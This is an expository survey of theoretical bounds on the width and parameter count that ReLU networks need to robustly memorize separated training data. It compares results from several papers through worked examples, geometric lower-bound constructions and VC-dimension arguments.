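# How large a ReLU network must be to fit separated training data within a perturbation ball

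## The problem and how its cost is measured

A neural network memorizes a set of training examples when it labels all of them correctly. It memorizes them robustly when it also labels correctly every input within a fixed distance of each example. Trained classifiers are often not robust in this sense. A change too small for a person to notice can flip the label, and researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2024) gives a plainer case, a road sign with graffiti or a sticker on it, which a driving system still has to read correctly.

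Research on how large a network must be to memorize N examples goes back to the 1960s, but most of the size bounds for the robust version date from 2022 or later. Those bounds depend on the size of the perturbations relative to the distance between the classes. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, show that very small perturbations leave the necessary number of parameters unchanged, up to logarithmic factors, and that larger ones increase it. For most perturbation sizes, the best lower and upper bounds still differ.

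### Networks, data and balls

A ReLU network is a sequence of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a vector of biases, and replaces every negative entry of the result with zero. This last step is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). The output layer omits only the ReLU, and in this problem it returns a single number. The resulting function is continuous and piecewise linear.

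The width of the network is the number of units in its largest hidden layer. Its depth L is the number of layers, including the output layer. Some papers don't count the output layer, so their depths are lower by one. The width of the first hidden layer has its own symbol, m, because all later layers depend on the input only through that layer's m outputs.

The data are N distinct points x₁, …, x_N with d coordinates each, and every point xᵢ has a label yᵢ from 1 to C. The separation ε is half the smallest distance between two points with different labels. Points with the same label may lie as close together as they like. Around each point sits a ball of radius μ, the perturbation radius, and a network f robustly memorizes the data when

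f(x′) = yᵢ for every i and every x′ within distance μ of xᵢ.

The robustness ratio is ρ = μ/ε.

A small case shows what this demands. Put a point with label 1 at position 0 on a line and a point with label 2 at position 4. The distance is 4, so ε = 2. With μ = 1 the ratio is ½, and the network has to output 1 everywhere from −1 to 1 and 2 everywhere from 3 to 5. Between 1 and 3 any output will do. Two hidden units are enough:

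f(x) = 1 + ½·max(0, x − 1) − ½·max(0, x − 3).

This function equals 1 up to x = 1, rises linearly to 2 at x = 3, and stays at 2 afterwards. If μ grows to 1.9, the entire rise must happen between 1.9 and 2.1, so the slope increases from ½ to 5. The network still has two hidden units. With two points on a line, robustness therefore requires larger weights but not a larger network, so any increase in size must come from having many points, many coordinates or both.

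Two weaker notions in the literature are easy to confuse. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) uses the robust training error, which is the share of training points whose ball contains at least one misclassified input. Robust memorization means that this share is zero. For one of their constructions, Kim and colleagues instead bound the probability that an input drawn uniformly from a ball gets the wrong output, requiring it to stay below some small η in every ball. If a network misclassifies only a tiny region inside each ball, its robust training error is 100%, but it meets the η condition for any η larger than that region's share of the ball. An attacker would search the ball for exactly that region, so the η condition is a much weaker security guarantee.

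### Why the ratio stays below 1, and why nothing else about scale matters

If ρ is above 1, the problem has no solution. The midpoint between the two closest points with different labels is at distance ε from each. Since ε is less than μ, the midpoint lies in both points' balls and would need two labels.

At ρ = 1, whether any function works depends on whether the balls include their surfaces. With closed balls, the midpoint again belongs to both and no function works. With open balls, which Kim and colleagues use, the two balls touch without overlapping, so a function that jumps at the midpoint works. A ReLU network cannot jump because it is continuous. In the example above with μ = 2, its output would have to be 1 for every x just below 2 and 2 for every x just above it. Below ρ = 1, the choice between open and closed balls makes no difference here, since a continuous function that equals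 yᵢ throughout an open ball also equals yᵢ on its surface.

Only ratios μ/ε between 0 and 1 therefore need to be considered. Kim and colleagues also explain why the required network size depends on μ and ε only through this ratio. Suppose f robustly memorizes a dataset with separation ε and radius μ. Multiplying every data point by some c > 0 changes the separation to cε, and the function f(x/c) robustly memorizes the new data with radius cμ. Building f(x/c) only requires dividing the first weight matrix by c, so the architecture and the number of parameters stay the same. In the two-point example, moving the second point from 4 to 40 and increasing the radius from 1 to 10 only changes the two first-layer weights from 1 to 0.1. Lower bounds carry over too, because if the scaled data needed fewer parameters than the original, reversing the scaling would give a network of that smaller size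 for the original data.

Two quantities remain after scaling, and they enter some of the bounds through logarithms. One is the spread of the data in units of ε. The other is how close ρ is to 1, because the space in which the network can change its output shrinks with 1 − ρ.

### Converting between papers

Four groups have proved most of the results on robust memorization, and almost no two state the problem the same way. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) uses the full distance between classes as its unit, while Kim and colleagues use half, so the largest possible ratio of perturbation radius to unit is ½ in the Egosi paper's notation. Yu and colleagues also use the full distance, but they measure it in ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2, the ordinary straight-line distance. In ℓ∞, the distance between two points is the largest difference in any single coordinate,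 and a "ball" is a cube.

| Work | Distance | Smallest distance between classes | Radius | ρ in its symbols | How the label comes from the output | Parameters counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | ℓ2, extended to others | 2ε | μ | μ/ε | output equals the label | all entries |
| Egosi and colleagues | ℓ2, extended to others | δ | σ | 2σ/δ | output equals the label | width and depth only |
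| Yu and colleagues | ℓ∞ | λ | μ | 2μ/λ | nearest label | nonzero entries |
| Li and colleagues | ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | at least 2ε | δ | δ/ε when the distance is exactly 2ε; construction needs δ/ε below ½ | sign of the output | nonzero entries |

The letter δ stands for the distance between classes in one paper and for the perturbation radius in another. Because of the restriction in the last row, the construction of Li and colleagues only works for radii up to a quarter of the distance between classes, half of what is geometrically possible. Yu and colleagues made a point of covering the remaining possible radii. They call a family of networks an *optimal* robust memorization for a dataset if, for every ρ below 1, the family contains a suitable network.

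The differences between ways of reading a label from the network's output are mostly harmless. If the output equals the correct label exactly, that label is also the nearest one, and when the labels are −1 and +1, the output has the right sign. Upper bounds for exact outputs therefore also hold for the looser readings, and lower bounds for a looser reading also hold for exact outputs.

A given value of ρ, such as 0.5, is a different requirement in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞, although the notation doesn't show the difference. In d dimensions, a cube that reaches a distance r along each axis has corners at straight-line distance r√d from its centre, so an ℓ2 ball needs radius r√d to cover an ℓ∞ ball of radius r. An ℓ2 guarantee at ratio ρ therefore yields, by this route, an ℓ∞ guarantee only at ρ/√d, which is 100 times smaller for data with 10,000 coordinates. Egosi and colleagues find the same factor when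 they measure the separation in ℓ2 and the perturbation in ℓ∞, where the limit on σ/δ drops from ½ to 1/(2√d).

### Two ways to count parameters

Kim and colleagues count every entry of every weight matrix and bias vector, zeros included. If the layers have widths d₀ = d, d₁, …, d_L = 1, the count is

P = (d₀ + 1)·d₁ + (d₁ + 1)·d₂ + … + (d_{L−1} + 1)·d_L.

The two-point network has one input, two hidden units and one output, so it has 2·2 + 3·1 = 7 parameters. Many other papers count only the nonzero parameters, a convention from the theory of network capacity, where parameters correspond to the edges of a graph.

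A wide, sparse network can have far fewer nonzero weights than total weights. Robust constructions often need the original input again in late layers, so they carry all d coordinates forward from layer to layer. Copying them takes d nonzero weights per layer, but the copying matrix has d² entries. Over a depth proportional to N, the nonzero count therefore grows like Nd, while the full count grows like Nd².

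A network can have far fewer nonzero parameters than matrix entries. The network of Yu and colleagues has width 3d + 1, depth 2N + 1 and exactly (N − 1)(12d + 5) + 2 nonzero parameters, which is 1,203,797 for N = 1,000 points with d = 100 coordinates. If every hidden layer has the full width of 301, the matrices hold about 182 million entries, roughly 150 times as many. The distinction hardly matters for a network of constant width, because a hidden layer of 12 units that follows another of 12 has only 156 entries in total, including zeros.

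Kim and colleagues prefer the full count because it matches how software usually stores the matrices. This is a fair reason for ordinary dense networks, but a weaker one for hardware or formats that exploit sparsity. The choice of count also affects which lower bounds are available. If the first hidden layer must have at least m units, its weight matrix has at least md entries, so a lower bound on width gives a lower bound on the full count. It doesn't give the same bound on the nonzero count, since most of those entries might be zero. Any lower bound on the nonzero count also holds for the full count. From here on, P means the full count unless stated otherwise.

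Nearly all the bounds are asymptotic. O(g) means at most a constant times g, Ω(g) means at least a constant times g, and Θ(g) means both. A tilde, as in Õ(g), also drops logarithmic factors. These formulas describe how the network's size grows with N, d and ρ. Their constants can be large, so they are a poor guide to how many parameters a particular dataset needs.

### What the bounds claim about a dataset

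In this field, an upper bound is a theorem that, for given N, d, C and ρ, one architecture can robustly memorize every dataset of that size with suitable weights. The architecture is fixed before the dataset is chosen, so only the weights may depend on the data. Kim and colleagues confirm that their constructions follow this order. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

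A lower bound, by contrast, shows that there is some dataset that no network below a certain size can robustly memorize, whatever its weights. The lower bounds of Kim and colleagues are stronger than needed to match the upper bounds, because they rule out all networks with at most P parameters, even if the architecture is chosen separately for each dataset.

A particular dataset may therefore need fewer parameters than a lower bound states. For example, two classes in d dimensions might have first coordinates of at most −ε for every point of class 1 and at least ε for every point of class 2, with one pair directly opposite each other so that the separation is exactly ε. The climbing function from the two-point example, applied to the first coordinate alone, robustly memorizes these data for every ρ below 1. It needs two hidden units and 2d + 5 parameters, however many points there are. For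 a million points with 3,072 coordinates (the size of a small colour image), it needs 6,149 parameters.

Li and colleagues prove a lower bound of Ω(√(Nd)) parameters, which Kim and colleagues state more precisely: if networks with P parameters can robustly memorize *all* datasets of N points in d dimensions, at a ratio close enough to 1, then P is at least of order √(Nd). Li and colleagues' wording could suggest that every separated dataset needs that many parameters, but this example uses only 2d + 5, however large N is.

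Real data presumably fall between the worst case and data that split neatly into two half-spaces, but bounds that account for the particular dataset are still rare. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) mentions one from 2024, for memorization without perturbation balls, that improves on the worst-case estimates when the data are benignly arranged.

### VC dimension and the cost without balls

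Many of the lower bounds on parameters rely on the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A family of classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling those points with two labels, some member of the family produces that labeling. The VC dimension of the family is the size of the largest set it shatters.

Classifiers on a line that output 1 to the right of some threshold and 0 to the left have VC dimension 1. This is because they can give a single point either label, but they cannot label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0.

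The label a ReLU network assigns is the sign of its output. Theorists have known since the 1990s that the VC dimension of networks with P parameters is O(P²). In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) sharpened this to O(PL log P) for depth L, which is an improvement unless L is nearly as large as P. If networks with P parameters can memorize every labelled set of N points, they shatter some set of N points, so N is at most a constant times P², and P = Ω(√N).

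The lower bound from that argument is tight up to logarithmic factors, even though the argument only uses the ability to shatter one set of N points, possibly a very convenient one, and memorization has to work for every such set. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) proves this by constructing networks of width 12 with Õ(√N) parameters that fit any N points. The construction encodes information about many points in the binary digits of a few weights. Fitting the points without the balls around them therefore takes Θ̃(√N) parameters.

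The result requires the dimension d to be at most of order √N, since the first layer needs d weights just to read the input. All the points, including those with the same label, must also be some distance apart and lie within a bounded region. The required size grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the region's radius to that distance, so the condition is mild unless the distance is extremely small. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, cite a proof that Ω(N) parameters are necessary when the distance is exponentially small in N, even with only two labels.

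Yang and Yang also showed that networks with width times depth of order √N, up to logarithmic factors, suffice when the smallest distance shrinks at most polynomially in N and the number of labels grows at most polynomially in N. A network of width W and depth L has about W²L parameters, which is about W√N for these networks, so the narrow, deep ones have the fewest parameters.

Every ball contains its own centre, so a network that robustly memorizes the data also fits the points themselves. The Ω(√N) lower bound for fitting the points therefore also applies to robust memorization, at every ratio ρ.

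## The width the first layer needs

The Ω(√N) bound does not account for the perturbation balls. When their radius is positive, the first hidden layer also needs a minimum number of units. This minimum grows with ρ and with the number of coordinates, regardless of how deep the rest of the network is. Several groups have found experimentally that wider networks tend to be more robust, and Egosi and colleagues cite this as a reason to study width. The bounds hold for every choice of weights, so they do not depend on how the network is trained.

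### How a narrow first layer merges balls

Let W be the weight matrix of the first hidden layer, with m rows and d columns. If two inputs x and x′ satisfy Wx = Wx′, the layer returns the same m numbers for both, so the network's final output is the same too. More depth, wider later layers or a different activation function can't undo this. (The argument doesn't cover networks with skip connections that carry the input past the first layer.)

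The first layer's width hardly matters when the network only has to fit the points. A single unit with randomly chosen weights almost surely computes a different weighted sum for each of N distinct points. With balls, the first layer's weight matrix W has to keep every input in one ball apart from every input in each differently labelled ball, and there are infinitely many such pairs.

The null space of W, which is the set of vectors v with Wv = 0, turns this into a question about distances. Wx = Wx′ holds exactly when x − x′ lies in the null space. If x ranges over the ball around xᵢ and x′ over the ball around xⱼ, the differences x − x′ fill a ball of radius 2μ around xᵢ − xⱼ. Robust memorization therefore requires that

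distance from xᵢ − xⱼ to the null space of W ≥ 2μ whenever yᵢ ≠ yⱼ.

This condition is also nearly sufficient. If all these distances are strictly larger than 2μ, W maps differently labelled balls to sets that don't touch, and a large enough network after the first layer can then label them correctly.

With m units, the null space has dimension at least d − m, so fewer units mean a larger null space, which is harder to keep away from the differences. To prove a lower bound on width, one looks for a dataset such that every subspace of that dimension is close to at least one difference.

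### A bound of ρ²d from d + 1 points

Kim and colleagues use a dataset whose N = d + 1 points are the origin and the d standard basis vectors e₁, …, e_d. The basis vectors all have one label and the origin has the other. Every basis vector is at distance 1 from the origin, so ε = ½ and 2μ = ρ. The null space of W must therefore be at distance at least ρ from every eⱼ.

It can't do this if m is small. The null space consists of all vectors orthogonal to the rows of W, so the distance from eⱼ to it is the length of the projection of eⱼ onto the row space, the space that the rows span. Let u₁, …, u_r be perpendicular unit vectors that span the row space. There are at most m of them, because W has m rows. The squared distance from eⱼ to the null space is then

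(jth coordinate of u₁)² + … + (jth coordinate of u_r)².

Now add these squared distances over all j from 1 to d. Each uₗ contributes the sum of all its squared coordinates, which is 1 because it is a unit vector. The total is r, so it is at most m. If d numbers add up to at most m, at least one of them is at most m/d. Some basis vector therefore lies within √(m/d) of the null space, and ρ can be at most √(m/d). Rearranged, this is

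m ≥ ρ²d.

When d = 2, the three points are (1, 0), (0, 1) and the origin. A single unit that adds the two coordinates has the null space x₂ = −x₁, a line at distance 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 from both basis vectors. Any line through the origin that is farther from one of them is closer to the other. One first-layer unit is therefore enough for ρ below 0.707 but not above it.

The bound can't be improved for this dataset, at least when m divides d. If the coordinates are split into m equal groups and each unit sums one group, every basis vector is at distance exactly √(m/d) from the null space, so m units are enough for every ρ below √(m/d).

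Without the perturbation balls, one unit can separate the classes, because the coordinates sum to 0 at the origin and 1 at every basis vector. But a perturbation can shift all the coordinates in the same direction. A shift of length μ, spread evenly over d coordinates, changes their sum by μ√d. For d = 3,072 and ρ = 0.5, μ is ¼ and the sum can change by almost 14, although the sums for the two classes differ by only 1. Summing over smaller groups of coordinates limits this effect but requires more units.

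### Fewer points, more points

If N − 1 is smaller than d, the dataset has room for only N − 1 of the basis vectors. Their squared distances to the null space still add up to at most m, so one of them is at most m/(N − 1), and m must be at least ρ²(N − 1). If N − 1 is larger than d, Kim and colleagues add the points 2e₁, 3e₁, …, (N − d)e₁, all with the same label as the basis vectors. These points are at least 2 away from the origin, so ε remains ½. They can only make the task harder, and the bound ρ²d still applies. Together, the two cases give

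m ≥ ρ² min(N − 1, d).

The dataset doesn't depend on ρ. For given N and d, the same points force the bound at every ratio between 0 and 1.

In ℓ2, min(N − 1, d) first-layer units are always enough to keep differently labelled balls apart. With d units, the layer can pass on all d coordinates. N − 1 units are also enough because N points lie in an affine subspace of dimension at most N − 1, and projecting orthogonally onto a parallel linear subspace preserves the distances between the points and the radii of the balls. Some data require at least ρ² min(N − 1, d) units.

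### The bound in numbers

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has d = 3,072 coordinates. At ρ = 0.5 and with at least 3,073 training points, the first layer needs at least 0.25 · 3,072 = 768 units. A dense layer of 768 units has 768 · 3,072 = 2,359,296 weights. With 1,000 training points, the bound drops to 250 units. Halving the ratio ρ divides the bound by four.

This gives a full parameter count of P = Ω((ρ² min(N, d) + 1)·d), where the 1 is added because even the smallest network has one first-layer unit. The width bound exceeds one unit only when ρ is above 1/√min(N − 1, d), which is about 0.018 for these images with N > d.

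The number of nonzero weights can be far lower. For ρ slightly below 0.5, a first layer of 768 units that each add up four coordinates is enough for the basis-vector data, and it has only 3,072 nonzero weights. Convolutional layers also keep the parameter count low, by reusing the same weights at every position. A standard first convolution with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels outputs 65,536 numbers for a 32 × 32 color image, far more than 768, but has only 1,792 parameters. The 2.4 million parameters therefore come from using a dense layer, and the width requirement is more general.

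The width bound also rules out constant-width networks such as the width-12 ones of Vardi and colleagues. With d = 3,072, no network with 12 first-layer units can robustly memorize the basis-vector data once ρ exceeds √(12/3,072) = 0.0625.

### Cubes and other balls

The earliest of these width bounds is for the ℓ∞ norm, where the balls are cubes. Yu and colleagues proved that if a network's width is below d and N is at least d + 1, there is a dataset, and a radius below half the distance between its classes, at which the network can't robustly memorize it. Their proof also starts from the first weight matrix, which has fewer than d rows. They call a robust memorization optimal if it works for every ρ below 1, so an optimal one needs width at least d.

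According to Kim and colleagues, that theorem applies when ρ ≥ 0.8. They improve on it by showing that in ℓ∞ the first layer needs at least min(N − 1, d) units for every ρ above ½, without assuming N > d. Their proof again uses the basis vectors and the origin, and for N > d it is short enough to give in full.

Suppose the first layer has fewer than d units. Its null space then contains a nonzero vector z. Scale z so that its largest coordinate, say the jth, is 1 and all the others lie between −1 and 1. Then z/2 has ½ in position j and at most ½ in absolute value everywhere else, so w = z/2 − eⱼ has no coordinate larger than ½ in absolute value. Now take the two inputs

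x = eⱼ + w/2 and x′ = −w/2.

Each coordinate of x differs from that of eⱼ by at most ¼, and the same holds for x′ and the origin. The difference x − x′ is z/2, which lies in the null space, so the first layer gives the same output for both. Since ε = ½, the radius μ exceeds ¼ when ρ > ½, so both inputs are inside their cubes. They need different labels, but the network gives them the same output. When N − 1 < d, the same argument works within the first N − 1 coordinates.

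At ratios up to ½, the bound in ℓ∞ is still ρ² min(N − 1, d). For d = 3,072 and N > d, it jumps from 768 units at ρ = 0.5 to 3,072 just above, or from 2.4 million dense weights to 9.4 million. Part of this jump reflects a real increase in the width required. If d is even, d/2 first-layer units that each add two coordinates are enough for the basis-vector data at every ρ below ½, but above ½ the same data require d units.

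The bound for ℓ2 also holds for every ℓp distance with p ≥ 2. The basis vectors are at distance 1 from the origin in all of these distances, and an ℓp ball with p ≥ 2 contains the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, so a network that fits the data on the ℓp balls also fits it on the ℓ2 balls. For p between 1 and 2, the largest ℓ2 ball inside an ℓp ball has the ℓp ball's radius divided by d^(1/p − 1/2), and the bound is divided by the square of this factor. With p = 1.5, ρ = 0.5, d = 3,072 and N > d, the bound is 53 units, compared with 768 for ℓ2.

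At p = 1, the formula gives a number below 1, so it places no useful constraint on the width. This results from the dataset. In ℓ1, a perturbation of size μ changes the sum of the coordinates by at most μ, however many coordinates it affects. A single unit that computes the sum therefore separates the origin's ball from all the others for every ρ below 1.

### Two concentric spheres of points

Egosi and colleagues prove a different lower bound, which increases with the number of points. They fix a first-layer width k of at most d − 1 and construct a dataset for which every linear map to k dimensions merges two differently labelled balls.

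The construction uses two spheres centered at the origin of a subspace of dimension k + 1, an inner one of radius r and an outer one of radius r + 2ε. Half of the points have label 1 and lie on the inner sphere, spaced so densely that every location on that sphere is within μ of one of them. The other half have label 2 and lie on the outer sphere. They can be spaced much more coarsely, because every location on the outer sphere only has to be within r of one of them. The gap between the spheres keeps points with different labels at least 2ε apart.

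Now let W be any matrix with k rows. Its null space has dimension at least d − k, so it shares at least a line through the origin with the (k + 1)-dimensional subspace containing the spheres (two circles in a plane when k = 1). W maps every point on this line to zero.

The line crosses the outer sphere at some location u. The outer points are spaced so that one of them, b, with label 2, lies within r of u. The line therefore enters the ball of radius r around b and must cross its surface at some location v. The vector a′ = b − v has length r, so it lies on the inner sphere. The inner points are spaced so that one of them, a, with label 1, lies within μ of a′. So a′ is in the ball around a and must be given label 1. But b − a′ = v lies in the null space, so the first layer has the same output for a′ as for b, which has label 2.

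How many points this takes depends on r. Egosi and colleagues choose r = 2ε√ρ, which makes the inner sphere 2/√ρ times as large as the balls that have to cover it. The outer sphere is at most 2/√ρ times as large as its own covering balls. The surface of each sphere has dimension k, so about (C/√ρ)^k points are enough on each, for some constant C. Solving for ρ gives their theorem: a dataset of N points that no network of width k can robustly memorize exists whenever

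ρ > 4832 · N^(−2/k).

The large constant comes from a general estimate of how many balls it takes to cover a sphere. The exponent contains a 2 because the construction uses two classes of equal size. With N/2 points on each sphere, there are N²/4 differences between the classes, and the null space has to avoid all of them. If the second class were only the origin, there would be N − 1 differences, and the same kind of covering argument would give N^(−1/k).

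The theorem requires the first layer to have at least 2 log N / log(4832/ρ) units, as long as this number is below d. For fixed ρ, the width must therefore grow at least logarithmically with N. The threshold also holds for ℓp balls with p > 2 if the separation is measured in ℓ2. For p < 2, it increases by a factor of d^(1/p − 1/2). Even in ℓ1, where the basis vectors give no lower bound on the width, a large enough set of points on two spheres rules out narrow networks.

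Yu and colleagues state that for any radius below half of a given distance, however small, some dataset whose classes are at least that far apart requires width d. This can't be right for a fixed number of points N, because Egosi and colleagues construct networks narrower than d that robustly memorize every dataset of N points when the ratio is small enough (provided d is at least 8). The statement holds if N may grow as the radius shrinks, and the two spheres with k = d − 1 provide such a dataset.

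### Which bound is stronger

For N = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.5, the two-sphere theorem shows that the first layer needs at least 4 units. The theorem rules out width k when ρ exceeds a threshold, which is 4832/10,000 ≈ 0.48 for k = 3 and 4.8 for k = 4. It can't rule out width 4 because ρ is always below 1. The basis vectors give a lower bound of 768 units if the data have d = 3,072 coordinates. The table compares the two bounds at other ratios, for the same N and d.

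| ρ | Units needed, basis vectors | Dense first-layer weights for that many units | Units needed, two spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 3,072 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 3,072 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 31 | 95,232 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 768 | 2,359,296 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2,489 | 7,646,208 | 4 |

The two-sphere bound is stronger at small ratios, here up to about 0.025, but only by one or two units. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it is still informative where theirs is trivial. They say it first exceeds one unit at a ratio of 4832/N, but the formula they quote for the bound gives 4832/N², so the bound applies to even smaller balls than they suggest.

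The two-sphere bound is also stronger in low dimensions. With a million points and ρ = 0.5, it requires 4 units for data with 4 to 12 coordinates, while the basis vectors require at most 3. It is also larger when N is large enough, because it keeps growing with N while ρ²d does not. For d = 3,072 and ρ = 0.5, however, it exceeds 768 units only when N reaches about 10^1530. Ruling out width 12 at this ratio takes about 8 · 10²³ points on two spheres, but only 3,073 points in the basis-vector dataset.

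The basis vectors also largely answer a question that Egosi and colleagues left open. They could guarantee a linear map to k dimensions that keeps the balls apart only for ρ below a constant times √(k/d)·N^(−2/k), whereas their two-sphere threshold doesn't depend on d. They asked whether the factor √(k/d) was a weakness of their proof or whether the additional dimensions could allow a dataset to block every such map with fewer points. The basis vectors and the origin are such a dataset, since those d + 1 points block every such map once ρ exceeds √(k/d). When N is larger than d and k is at least of order log N, N^(−2/k) is bounded below by a constant, so the factor √(k/d) is unavoidable. For smaller k, there is still a gap between the ratios at which a map is guaranteed and those at which one is known to be impossible. At larger ratios, the required width is known up to logarithmic factors,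 because Kim and colleagues also construct networks of width Õ(ρ²d).

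## Lower bounds on the parameter count from VC dimension

The basis-vector bound on the first layer stops growing once there are more than d + 1 data points, and the parameter bound it gives includes parameters equal to zero. Extending the VC-dimension argument, which gave P = Ω(√N) for fitting the points alone, gives lower bounds that keep growing with N and also hold when only nonzero parameters are counted. The extended argument has three steps.

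1. A family of networks that robustly memorizes every dataset of N points can shatter a set of many more than N points.
2. The family's VC dimension is therefore much larger than N.
3. ReLU networks with P parameters have VC dimension O(P²), so P is at least of the order of the square root of the number of shattered points.

The shattered points are a fixed set of target points, distinct from the training points. For each way of labelling the target points, one builds a different dataset of N training points, placed so that every target point lies in the ball of a training point with the desired label. A network that robustly memorizes this dataset gives every target point its desired label. Because a ball can hold many target points, the shattered set can contain far more than N points, even though each dataset has only N labels.

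### Three free labels from two balls

Suppose the target points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) should get the labels 2, 1 and 2. We put a training point with label 2 at a = (1, −1, 1) and one with label 1 at b = −a = (−1, 1, −1). Each coordinate of a is 1 if the corresponding target point should get label 2, and −1 if it should get label 1.

The distance between a and b is 2√3, so ε = √3. The first target point has the same first coordinate as a and differs from it by 1 in each of the other two, so its distance from a is √2. The third target point is also √2 away from a, and the second is √2 away from b. Balls of radius √2 therefore reach all three target points, and this radius corresponds to a ratio of √2/√3 ≈ 0.816. (At exactly this ratio the target points lie on the surfaces of the balls, where a continuous network must still output the ball's label.)

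The other seven labellings work the same way. For example, if all three points should get label 2, the training points are (1, 1, 1) with label 2 and (−1, −1, −1) with label 1. Therefore, a family of networks that robustly memorizes every two-point dataset in three dimensions at ratio 0.816 or more shatters a set of three points.

In the plane, the same construction needs a ratio of only 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, but it yields two target points from two training points, which is no improvement on shattering the training points themselves.

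### Tiny clusters and the bound √(Nd)

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, use this idea to show that robustness requires more capacity. They consider N points that are all more than 2μ apart, with arbitrary labels −1 and +1. Suppose that, for every such dataset, a class of classifiers contains one that is correct on the entire ball of radius μ around every point. They prove that the class then has VC dimension Ω(Nd), whether or not the classifiers are neural networks.

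The proof uses N/2 clusters of d target points each. The points in a cluster lie a tiny distance from a common centre, one along each coordinate axis. For any labelling, a hyperplane through the centre separates the points labelled +1 from those labelled −1. The surface of a much larger ball is almost flat at the cluster's scale, so two such balls, one on each side of the hyperplane, can contain all the points on their own sides without touching each other. Two balls can therefore produce any labelling of d points, and N balls can produce any labelling of about Nd/2 points.

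For comparison, Gao and colleagues cite a four-layer network with O(N) parameters that can fit any N points. Its VC dimension is only O(N log N), so fitting the points without the balls around them doesn't require a VC dimension that grows with d.

Li and colleagues derived their lower bound of Ω(√(Nd)) parameters from the capacity theorem. If the VC dimension is at least of order Nd and at most of order P², then the parameter count P is at least of order √(Nd). Their proof leaves a logarithmic factor, but Goldberg and Jerrum's older O(P²) bound on the VC dimension removes it.

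They don't say for which ratios the bound holds. It can't hold for all of them, because at radius zero it would contradict the Õ(√N) networks of Vardi and colleagues. The definition that Gao and colleagues use only requires the points to be more than 2μ apart, so half the distance between the classes can be arbitrarily close to μ. A robust interpolation class must therefore handle every ratio below 1, and the theorem doesn't show how many parameters a class needs if it only handles, say, ρ = 0.5.

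### How the bound depends on the ratio

Kim and colleagues answered this by working out how many target points a pair of balls can control at a given ρ. Their construction extends the three-dimensional example above to k coordinates, with target points e₁, …, e_k. For each labelling, one training point has coordinates ±1 that match the desired labels, and the other is its negative.

The training points are 2√k apart, so ε = √k. Each target point agrees with its training point in one coordinate and differs by 1 in the other k − 1, so its distance from that training point is √(k − 1). The balls have radius ρ√k and reach the target points when

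ρ√k ≥ √(k − 1), or equivalently k ≤ 1/(1 − ρ²).

One pair of balls therefore controls ⌊1/(1 − ρ²)⌋ labels, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. To use all N training points, Kim and colleagues repeat the arrangement N/2 times along the first axis, with a distance of 2d² between neighbouring copies. This is far enough that training points from different copies are never closer than the two in a pair. The copies don't interfere, so the target points number about N/2 · 1/(1 − ρ²), and the networks shatter all of them. With the upper bound O(P²), this gives

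P = Ω(√(N/(1 − ρ²))) for ρ ≤ √(1 − 1/d).

The restriction on ρ comes from the number of coordinates. Each target point in a cluster needs its own axis, so k can't exceed d, and 1/(1 − ρ²) reaches d at ρ = √(1 − 1/d). At that ratio the bound is Ω(√(Nd)). The same bound holds for larger ratios because larger balls still contain the same target points.

The distance between the training points is the best choice for this arrangement. If both training points lie at distance t from the cluster's centre, in the same directions as before, the balls reach the target points when

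ρ² ≥ 1 − 2/(t√k) + 1/t².

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √k, where it equals 1 − 1/k. It approaches 1 for very large t, which corresponds to the tiny clusters of Gao and colleagues. Their proof therefore gives the right number of target points but works only when the balls nearly touch.

Li and colleagues present Ω(√(Nd)) as a lower bound in the same setting as their upper bound of Õ(Nd), but the two bounds apply to different perturbation sizes. The upper bound is for ratios below ½. The argument of Kim and colleagues gives √(Nd) only at ratios of √(1 − 1/d) or more, which is at least 0.707 for d ≥ 2.

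The proof uses a collection of datasets, one for each labelling of the target points, and shows that networks with too few parameters must fail on at least one of them, without identifying which one. The proof assumes two labels, but Kim and colleagues extend the bound to more. A last layer with one weight and one bias can separate one label from the rest, so a network for many labels needs at least about as many parameters as one for two labels.

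### How much this adds to √N

For small colour images (d = 3,072), the following table shows how many labels a pair of balls controls and how much the new bound exceeds √N, ignoring constants.

| ρ | Labels controlled by one pair of balls | Factor over √N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 7.09 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 22.4 |
| 0.99984 or more | 3,072 | 55.4 |

The argument improves on two ordinary training points only if a pair of balls controls at least three labels, so it adds nothing below ρ = 0.816. Even at ρ = 0.99 the gain is modest. The full factor of √d requires ρ to be within about 1/(2d) of 1, where the gap between the two closest balls is only about ε/d, or about 0.03% of ε for these images.

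Li and colleagues cite a 2020 finding that, in real datasets, the perturbation radius is often much smaller than the distance between classes. For such data, the VC argument gives a bound barely larger than the Ω(√N) that already holds without perturbation balls. The √(Nd) bound matters mainly for networks meant to work at every ratio below 1, such as the optimal robust memorizations of Yu and colleagues.

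### Why P parameters shatter at most order P² points

The upper bound on the VC dimension comes from a counting argument, and Bartlett and colleagues give a version that depends on the number of units U. Fix an input and treat the P parameters as variables. Whether the first unit is active depends on the sign of a polynomial in the parameters. Given which earlier units are active, the input to the next unit is also a polynomial in the parameters, and so on up to the output. Each unit is either active or inactive, and fewer than 2 · 3^U polynomial inequalities of degree at most U + 1 are enough to determine the label.

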